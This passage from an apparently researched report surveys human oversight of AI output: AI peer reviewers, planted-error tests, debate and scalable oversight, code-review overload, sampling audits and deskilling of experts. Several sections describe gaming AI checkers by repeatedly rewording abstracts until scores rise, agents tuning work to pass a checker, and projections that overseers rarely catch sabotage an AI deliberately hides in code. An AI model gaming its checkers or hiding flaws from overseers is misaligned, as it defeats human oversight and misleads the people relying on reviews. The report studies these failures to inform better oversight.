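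Other comparisons give less one-sided results, including two from 2026 that King and Worthington cite. For 119 papers at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 papers at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

The most detailed evidence comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating them. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But the top-rated human reviewers were more often correct, with 92% of their criticisms judged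 correct compared with 86% of GPT-5.2's.

This contradicts King and Worthington on accuracy. The newer model in their study may make fewer mistakes, or papers in the natural sciences may depend more on conventions that a model doesn't know. Kim and colleagues found that limited knowledge of subfields was among the main causes of incorrect criticisms. They also limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper but set no limit for people. They regard this as a stricter standard for the AI, though it may also have kept out weaker points.

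Their results on overlap bear on the addition rule. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing that any human reviewer had raised, and 82% of these were correct, so an AI reviewer can add something new to a human panel. A second AI reviewer adds less. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. An editor who replaced all the human reviewers with three AI models would therefore get far fewer than three independent opinions. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that the human reviewers had made.

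### Planted errors and reworded abstracts

Experiments with planted errors come closer to measuring detection. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Some were as small as a changed decimal, and others reversed the conclusion of a cited paper. The table gives the share of these errors that several AI reviewers detected. The short prompt is a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one contains nearly a thousand lines of instructions on what to check.

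| AI reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61% | 81% |
| Skepthical, several models with tools | 71% | 77% |

Readers learn very little when a journal says it uses "AI review", because the detection rate may be 11% or 81%. Knowing that a system has access to tools is not enough either, because it may not use them. The coding agent Claude Code could download the papers that a manuscript cited, but it never did so in the astrophysics test, even with the long prompt. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to read the cited papers. It detected 47% of citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for the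 next best system.

These figures cannot be converted to d′, which requires the share of sound passages that were flagged. Zubeldia and colleagues instead report the share of flags on clean papers that were false. They also did not test human reviewers, who may do worse. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, mention an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

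AI reviewers also struggle to judge how serious a fault is. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) gave four models 200 articles that leading journals had published that year. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 100% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. Publication does not prove that a paper is sound, but a model that recommends major revision or rejection for all 200 is no help in choosing between them. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each paper, the models found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws.

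*PaperAnchor* (2026) reports a related weakness. When five numbers in a paper were changed to contradict the rest of it, more than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the paper's score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. The AI reviewers may not have recognised the numbers they quoted as wrong. Whether or not they did, an editor who read only the scores would miss the problem.

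In all these tests, nobody was trying to get errors past the checker, as a real author may. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, had a model reword only the abstract of rejected papers, keep the version that an AI reviewer scored highest, and repeat. For about 38% of papers, this produced a statistically clear rise in the score, by up to 1.3 points out of 10 on average. The process took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

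Li and colleagues mainly attacked smaller, cheaper models, and some of the new abstracts exaggerated the findings. But *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) also raised scores across several mainstream models by changing only the presentation. Changing how the AI reviewer interpreted a paper worked much better than polishing its surface. An author can try twenty versions on an AI reviewer before submitting one, which is hardly possible with a human referee. AI agents that produce work and can consult the checker have the same advantage. A detection rate measured on accidental errors therefore probably overstates how many errors the checker will catch in work tuned to pass it.

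### When people and AI do better together

In experiments, combining people and AI usually hasn't beaten the better of the two alone, though it should if they make different mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average performances divided by the typical spread of results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

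The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers far more experiments, including ones with generative AI, and finds much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because most studies did not test the AI by itself. A company that only compares staff with and without AI will often see an improvement and may never learn that the AI would have done better alone.

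*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in the 2024 data, teams of a person and an AI did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person (an effect size of 0.46), and worse when it was the AI (−0.54). In one of the pooled experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. In another, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and people 55%, and together they were right 69% of the time.

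People in the hotel experiment must have overruled the AI too often when it was right. Shared blind spots cannot explain the result, because in the d′ model a team that weights its two sources properly never does worse than the better source, however much their errors overlap. Such a team could always ignore the weaker source. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) attributes the loss to people being poor at deciding when to trust the algorithm and when to trust themselves. Someone who knows the subject better than the machine does has a better basis for that decision, which may be why the bird-watchers gained.

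The averages are a poor guide to any one workplace because results varied greatly between experiments. Teams lost most on decision tasks, which include most checking, and gained on tasks that involved creating content. Nearly all the AI in the 2024 analysis was older and simpler than a modern language model, and the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. The 2026 update weakens the hope that this improvement was the start of a trend.

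Some arrangements avoid the problem by not asking the person to accept or reject a verdict. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe an experiment in which software commented on human reviews at a 2025 machine-learning conference before the reviewers finalised them. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, and blind assessors found the revised reviews more informative. The reviewers had already formed an opinion before they saw the comments, so they had no machine verdict to defer to.

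### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics partly avoids the problem of how to combine two fallible judges. Traditionally, a referee reads a proof line by line, looking for a step that does not follow. If the proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can do this instead. Its small core program accepts a step only if fixed logical rules allow it, so it misses no logical gaps unless that core has a bug.

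This reliability comes from the formal language, which most papers don't use. Language models are much less reliable when asked whether the mathematics in an ordinary paper looks right. When the leading systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested flagged mathematical errors in clean papers, 30% of the flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

A proof checker verifies the statement it receives, which may not be the one its author intended. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can write a claim that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove, and a valid proof of that claim won't prove the conjecture. A larger theory depends on many layers of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what a theorem means.

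The Yang–Mills proof of 2026 shows how much expertise it can take to check that formal definitions mean what they should. Pure Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and proving that the quantum version exists in four dimensions is half of a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of that half on 26 October. The checker could confirm that the conclusion followed from the definitions, but not that the definitions described the theory physicists have in mind. The official problem asks for a non-trivial theory, and mathematicians have long known how to construct trivial ones, in which particles never interact. If a formal definition were slightly too loose, a trivial theory might satisfy it.

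People therefore had to judge whether the formal statement matched the intended problem, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) also objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A proof checker could not have raised this objection, because it tests only whether a proof is valid, and deciding who deserves credit takes knowledge of the field's history.

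This division of labour helps oversight because a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so a few specialists can read them carefully even when nobody could read the whole argument. But the specialists need to know the subject deeply, and there may be very few of them. The arrangement is also hard to copy in other fields, such as care planning, where nobody has a formal definition of a good plan for a checker to work from.

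### Judging work beyond one's own ability

Where no such checker exists, people may have to judge work they could not have produced and do not fully understand. Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to make this possible, usually with help from other AI systems. Researchers test these methods on questions that only experts can answer. Non-experts judge an AI's answers with some form of assistance, and researchers compare their judgments with the experts' answers to see whether the assistance worked.

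*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments from 2025 in which people judged the answers of an AI they knew was usually but not always right. The simple forms of assistance gave no overall advantage. In the first experiment, seeing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong. In the second, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

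In an earlier, more encouraging experiment from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered difficult questions much better than they did alone, and also better than the assistant did alone. According to *Confirmation bias*, a reanalysis of earlier optimistic results suggests that people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. This explanation fits the team experiments, where people helped most when they were the stronger partner.

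Debate is a more ambitious method in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides who is right. Its proponents hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so an honest debater can show the judge the flaw in a dishonest one's argument. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

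In that experiment, the judges mainly lacked access to the text, and debaters could supply the missing passages as verified quotations. A judge who has all the information but cannot follow the reasoning is in a harder position, because quoting a line of a subtle proof does not settle a dispute for someone who does not understand the line. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that judges who could not see the source text did better with debate than when answering unaided, but that results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and logic.

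The gap in ability between the overseer and the AI also matters. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. It estimated how often a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly more capable one, would succeed across a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger chess player would expect to take about 91% of the points. The chain would succeed 52% of the time in debate, but only 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw that the stronger AI had deliberately hidden in code, and both rates fell further for wider gaps. These are projections from simple games, and real oversight could include other safeguards. Still, a reviewer who relies on AI assistance to find sabotage in code should not assume that it will work as well as it has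 in debates about short stories.

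## When output grows faster than people can review it

A reviewer who can recognise every fault in a piece of work still needs time to read it. The software engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that writing code used to be slower than reviewing it, and experienced developers could easily keep up with their junior colleagues' output. AI now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph, but people read no faster than before.

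Offices have the same problem with documents. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe staff who generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert, who spends hours correcting it. By their account, the author of a report once did about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and these shares have now reversed. A reviewer who could once keep up with four authors can therefore handle only a quarter of one author's output. The percentages come from a panel discussion with people in industry, so they are impressions rather than measurements.

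### How much of the work gets a check

Gan's formula for the share of output that gets a check, now with its upper limit of 100% written in, is

*φ* = min{1, *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*)}.

As before, machines can do a share *m* of the checking, and people have time *V* for *G* items that take *κ* each.

In the earlier example, programs check a fifth of a team's output and people have time to check half of the rest. If the output doubles, the share that gets checked falls from 60% to 40%. To get back to 60%, the team could double its review hours or halve the time it spends on each item. Otherwise, programs would have to check 47% of the output instead of 20%.

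A team with twice the review time it needs can double its output and still check all of it, so a small trial of an AI tool may reveal no problem. Once the spare time runs out, every further increase in output lowers the share that gets checked.

Gan's formula does not cover how many errors the unchecked work contains or how reviewers divide their attention. This matters because reviewers can halve *κ* themselves by skimming. If skimming also halves the share of errors they detect, they catch no more errors than if they had read half of the items properly, even though the records will show that they reviewed everything.

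### Code review under a target to double output

The most detailed measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year.

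| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Because the number of active developers also grew, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

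These figures fit Gan's formula well. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of pull requests, the share with a human comment would have fallen from 39% to about 19%, close to the 21% that He and colleagues found. The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, from 11% of a small total to 32% of a much larger one.

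Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may be because human comments had caught little that tests and AI reviewers would have missed. But neither measure would detect code that works today and is hard to modify next year, and He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The study also covered a single company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, where AI helped more than in old ones.

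The AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same authors. They attracted slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. Reviewers seem to have engaged with these changes but were short of time.

### What reviewers look for now

Reviewers can also save time by checking fewer things about each change. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large multinational software company, then surveyed 2,590 of its developers. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half also said they put more effort into checking that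 a change addressed the right problem.

Some interviewees welcomed this shift because AI tools now caught many of the small mistakes, but others had little choice. In the survey, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Authors in a hurry add to the pressure. One interviewee said, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

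Reviewers can check a change against its author's intent only if the author had one. Nearly half of the respondents said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while a quarter said this happened less often. When the author cannot explain a change, the reviewer has to work out its purpose before judging whether it achieves that purpose. However, respondents said that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become less common, perhaps because AI writes descriptions that authors would once have left blank.

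AI review tools have not solved the problem of volume. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it were slightly more likely to struggle with the number of reviews. Newman and colleagues suspect that overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI, which would explain the pattern even if AI made nothing worse.

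The tools may also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined projects that adopted GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer. People submitted many more pull requests in the first month, and the overall workload rose for maintainers, who look after a project and decide what to merge. In the formula, *m* rose but so did *G*. Maintainers also have little control over who sends them work. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61% of reviewers of AI-written pull requests considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, though only 26% called it a major one.

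Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey favoured moving some of the checking back to authors. Asked which two of 14 changes to how teams organise reviews would help most, they most often chose expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it, followed by giving reviewers more context about what the author intended. These are opinions, and nobody has yet measured whether such steps catch more faults.

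### Reviewers and area chairs at a research conference

Academic conferences publish unusually good records of how much reviewing they do. At ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, several reviewers assess each paper, and an area chair weighs their reports and helps reach a decision. The figures below come from Gan and Gan and from ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
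|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | +60% |
| Reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | +105% |
| Area chairs | 624 | 823 | +32% |
| Submissions per area chair | 11.6 | 14.1 | +22% |

The number of reviewers doubled because, from 2025, ICLR required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. The rule did not cover area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews, so the shortage moved to them.

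Reviewing at ICLR has kept up with submissions by one measure, the number of reviews per paper. Gan found that reviewed submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, while reviews per paper rose from three to nearly four by 2021 and have stayed there since. But the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, mostly before 2024. Both declines are small, and a shorter review isn't necessarily a worse one. Still, counting reviews per paper would not have revealed even a severe decline.

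Recruiting authors as reviewers also seems to have been a one-off gain. Submissions rose by another 68% for the 2026 conference, but ICLR reports that 18,054 people wrote the reviews, about as many as had been on the list the year before, so the average reviewer handled 4.2 papers, up from 2.6. On social media, Hiemstra (2026) put the number of submissions to the 2027 conference at 60,000. If that is right and each paper gets four reviews, 18,000 reviewers would have to handle about 13 papers each.

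The organisers of ICLR 2026 also had to check more than 75,000 reviews. They could not rely on people alone to find the bad ones, so they ran two programs that detect AI-written text and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. They also used a program to search every submission for invented references, and at least three people then looked at each paper it flagged. The program raised many false alarms, but it left people a manageable number of papers to check.

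Much more of the checking could be automated. Gan estimates that about half of ICLR submissions make claims based on benchmarks, which someone could in principle test by rerunning the code. Reviewers read these papers but do not rerun the code, so the share checked by machine remains close to zero. Some journals limit submissions instead. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, introduced a yearly quota for each author in June 2026.

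### Checking a random sample

When people cannot read everything, the usual response is to read a random sample. If a share *p* of the items is faulty and the auditor detects a share *D* of the faults, the chance that an audit of *n* items will find at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *pD*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives the required sample.

| Share of items that are faulty | Auditor detects every fault | Auditor misses half |
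|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 6 million |

Total output does not appear in the formula, so a sample of 299 is enough whether the system produces ten thousand items or ten million, provided the auditor picks the sample at random. At ten minutes per item, the audit takes about 50 hours. Sampling therefore avoids the problem in Gan's formula, because the audit does not have to grow with output.

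The audit estimates the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. If 1% of 100,000 items are faulty, a sample of 299 will contain about three of the 1,000 faulty items. The audit is useful when a single fault does little harm and the faults in the sample lead someone to a cause they can fix. A sample with no faults shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%, so there could still be hundreds of faulty items.

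False alarms take up time too. A reviewer who detects half of all faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items would flag about 15 sound items in that sample, along with one or two faulty ones. Someone has to recheck all of them before the audit yields an error rate.

Sampling is unlikely to catch rare faults. Suppose one AI-written change in a million would wipe a customer database. A company that makes 200,000 changes a year would have to read 15 years' worth of them to have a 95% chance of seeing one such fault, and by then it would probably have lost at least one database.

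Reading more items each day does little to catch faults that occur together. Suppose a system works perfectly on 99 days out of 100 but gets everything wrong on the other day because of a bad update. Its average error rate is 1%. An auditor who reads 299 items every day for a month has only a 26% chance of encountering a bad day, almost the same as if they read one item a day. To be 95% sure of encountering a bad day, the auditor needs 299 days. A random sample from a whole year's output would probably include some of the faulty items, but only after customers had received them. AI systems are prone to this because thousands of users may depend on the same model, and an update can change how it behaves for all of them at once.

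The auditor's mistakes can also be correlated. The table assumes that an auditor who misses half of the faults misses them at random, so doubling the sample makes up for it. If the auditor always misses one kind of fault, such as a subtle security hole, no sample is large enough to reveal it. Planting known faults of several kinds in the sample can show whether the auditor misses faults at random or consistently misses one kind.

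Auditors can review far fewer changes if they know where faults are likely to be. Suppose one change in a thousand is faulty, but all the faulty ones are among the 5% that affect payments. Within that group, one in 50 is faulty, so an auditor needs a random sample of only 149 changes, instead of 2,995, for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty change. But if some faults are elsewhere, an auditor who looks only at payments will miss them.

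### Whether people should still read code

Software developers disagree about how much code people should review. Newman and colleagues describe the extremes. Guidelines from the software security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating system require human review of every pull request, while the company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code. Most of the serious argument is between two less absolute positions.

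Osmani would keep people reading the changes that matter most. How carefully to review depends on what happens if the code breaks, how long it will be in use and how many people need to understand it. Someone building a prototype for a few friends can rely mainly on tests, while a team that handles customers' money cannot. Osmani uses AI agents to sort incoming pull requests, which leaves more time for the difficult ones. In their study, He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

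Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, starts from the rule "I will not read a line of this code" and looks for other ways to catch faults. Automatic rules block typical AI mistakes, such as duplicated code and tests that prove nothing. Several different models then review each change. One is given only the change, another the whole codebase and another only the specification, so they share fewer blind spots than a single model checking its own work. Martin still writes the requirements and tests the finished program as a user would. For a service that reports live football scores, this means checking that the scores match the game, that responses arrive within 200 milliseconds and that no passwords leak.

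Martin accepts that some bugs will reach users, and argues that this matters less when AI can fix them quickly. That argument is convincing for a wrong football score, which somebody will notice and a developer can correct within minutes. It is much less convincing for a leaked password or months of corrupted records, because fixing the code quickly does not undo the harm. Like sampling, monitoring works well only for failures that are frequent and visible.

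Osmani's approach depends on recognising the important changes in advance, which can be hard. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change that fixed its intended problem but introduced a fault in the way people nearly always view their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the change. Someone sorting changes by risk could easily have put a small bug fix in the low-risk pile. But a test of ordinary mail viewing would have caught the fault, which supports Martin's case for testing what a program does.

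Both positions let machines read most of the code and leave people to decide what the software is for. They disagree about the fairly few changes that could do serious or irreversible damage. The case for a human reader is stronger there, because tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of. For routine changes that are easy to undo, revert rates stayed flat at He and colleagues' company, which supports Martin's position.

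People would still be short of time if they stopped reading the output. Martin writes that keeping requirements accurate at this speed is still partly unsolved, and expects it to be the next bottleneck. If AI lets a team build ten times as many features, somebody has to decide what each one should do and try it out. A program that follows a mistaken requirement may also pass review by several models.

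## How experts lose the skill to check

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because people no longer practise it. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, distinguishes it from trainees never acquiring the skill. A team that stops reading routine code still needs somebody who can read it when something breaks. Hospitals and airlines likewise count on staff who learned the work before a machine took over much of it. Deskilling is hard to notice while the machine works, because nobody sees what the staff could do without it.

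### The operator as backup

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in process plants and cockpits. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process partly because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operator now controls the process by hand only when something has gone wrong, and so has had little recent practice when the work calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal.

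An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that a former expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. They also have trouble telling whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own clumsy control.

Operators also get worse at diagnosing problems, because people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use. An operator who takes over in an emergency lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Practice can restore a faded skill, but even a well-practised operator needs time and information to understand the current situation.

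Watching a machine is poor practice for running it. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned when they ran plants manually. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge did not measure how fast the skills fade, and the rate probably differs a good deal between skills.

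### Pilots and accountants

In aviation, automation seems to erode mental skills more than manual ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* and Gan and Gan both cite a 2014 study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that cockpit automation left pilots' manual control largely intact but made their minds wander more and weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The mental losses matter more for oversight, because someone who reviews AI's work needs diagnostic skill far more than manual skill.

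Manual skill also depends on practice. Gan and Gan describe a 2016 study in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school. This is a correlation, and pilots who often fly by hand may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Still, it gives employers reason to doubt that long experience will preserve a skill that a worker hasn't used recently.

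There is less evidence from office work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) described an accounting firm that discovered its staff had lost a skill only when it withdrew the software that had been doing the work. One firm cannot show how common this is, but the case illustrates why an employer might find out late, because it can tell little about its staff's own skills from good results they produce with software.

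### Endoscopists in Poland

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can help doctors find adenomas by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

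In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the tool arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after that, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

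Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before they had the tool and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a small decline or a very large one. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their unaided rate before they had the tool.

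Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI, by comparing doctors using AI with unaided doctors who had already become less careful from using it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

Zhou's main concern is that the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much doctors find. Detection rates were low throughout, at 25.7% overall against an American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors who start with a higher rate.

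The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out in comments quoted by Science Media Centre Spain. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of this rise to Poland suspending its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. That could have changed both the doctors' workload and the kind of patient they saw.

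The larger share of men among the later patients (45% against 38%) counts against the critics, because men have adenomas more often, which should have raised detection. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it.

The number of adenomas found per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. Critics also note that this drop was not statistically significant, but that objection is weak because a drop of this size only narrowly missed the usual threshold. Their case is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, where the average hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). If the doctors did miss more, they seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison.

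Even if the decline is real, lack of practice may not be the cause. Nearly half of the later examinations were still unaided, and the study ended about three months after the tool arrived. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise adenomas that quickly while still looking for them without help. They may instead have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they used AI.

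In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on a tool to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel surface or deciding which growths matter. On this view, the change is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied to this and other letters by describing their study as hypothesis-generating and calling for better trials.

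### Two studies that found no decline

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Counting these polyps is quicker than counting adenomas because it needs no laboratory test.

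| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The trial is therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the one in Poland, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

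The experienced doctors also detected no more with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked the tool and did not use it effectively. Doctors who hardly rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill from using it, so this group may be a poor test of whether AI erodes skill.

The two studies also measured unaided performance under different conditions. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after AI use had ended altogether. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear some time after people stop using the tool. That recovery would help doctors in the long run, but it could come too late for patients examined on the day the AI breaks down, because whoever takes over has to perform well immediately.

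The other study was done at a single centre in Japan, where half of the endoscopy rooms had AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 examinations from 2021 to 2023. In rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them, while the others showed no significant change. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the same team suggested that doctors may have learned from the AI and used the skill when working without it. But doctors can also improve over three years for unrelated reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and that improvement could hide a loss caused by AI.

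### Why a careful employer keeps less skill

In all three studies, the doctors kept doing examinations without AI or went back to them. An employer with an excellent automatic checker may stop paying for such practice. In Gan and Gan's model of this decision, the employer keeps less human skill even if nobody is lazy or trusts the machine too much.

In the model, the squared d′ values of two independent checkers add up to their combined squared d′. The earlier reviewer, who alone detects half of all faults at a 5% false-alarm rate, has a squared d′ of 2.71. If training raises this to 3.71, how much detection improves depends on the automatic checker working alongside the reviewer.

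| Automatic checker | Detection before training | Detection after training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 61% | 11 |
| Weak (d′ of 1.5) | 72% | 79% | 6.7 |
| Medium (d′ of 2.5) | 91% | 93% | 2.3 |
| Strong (d′ of 4) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

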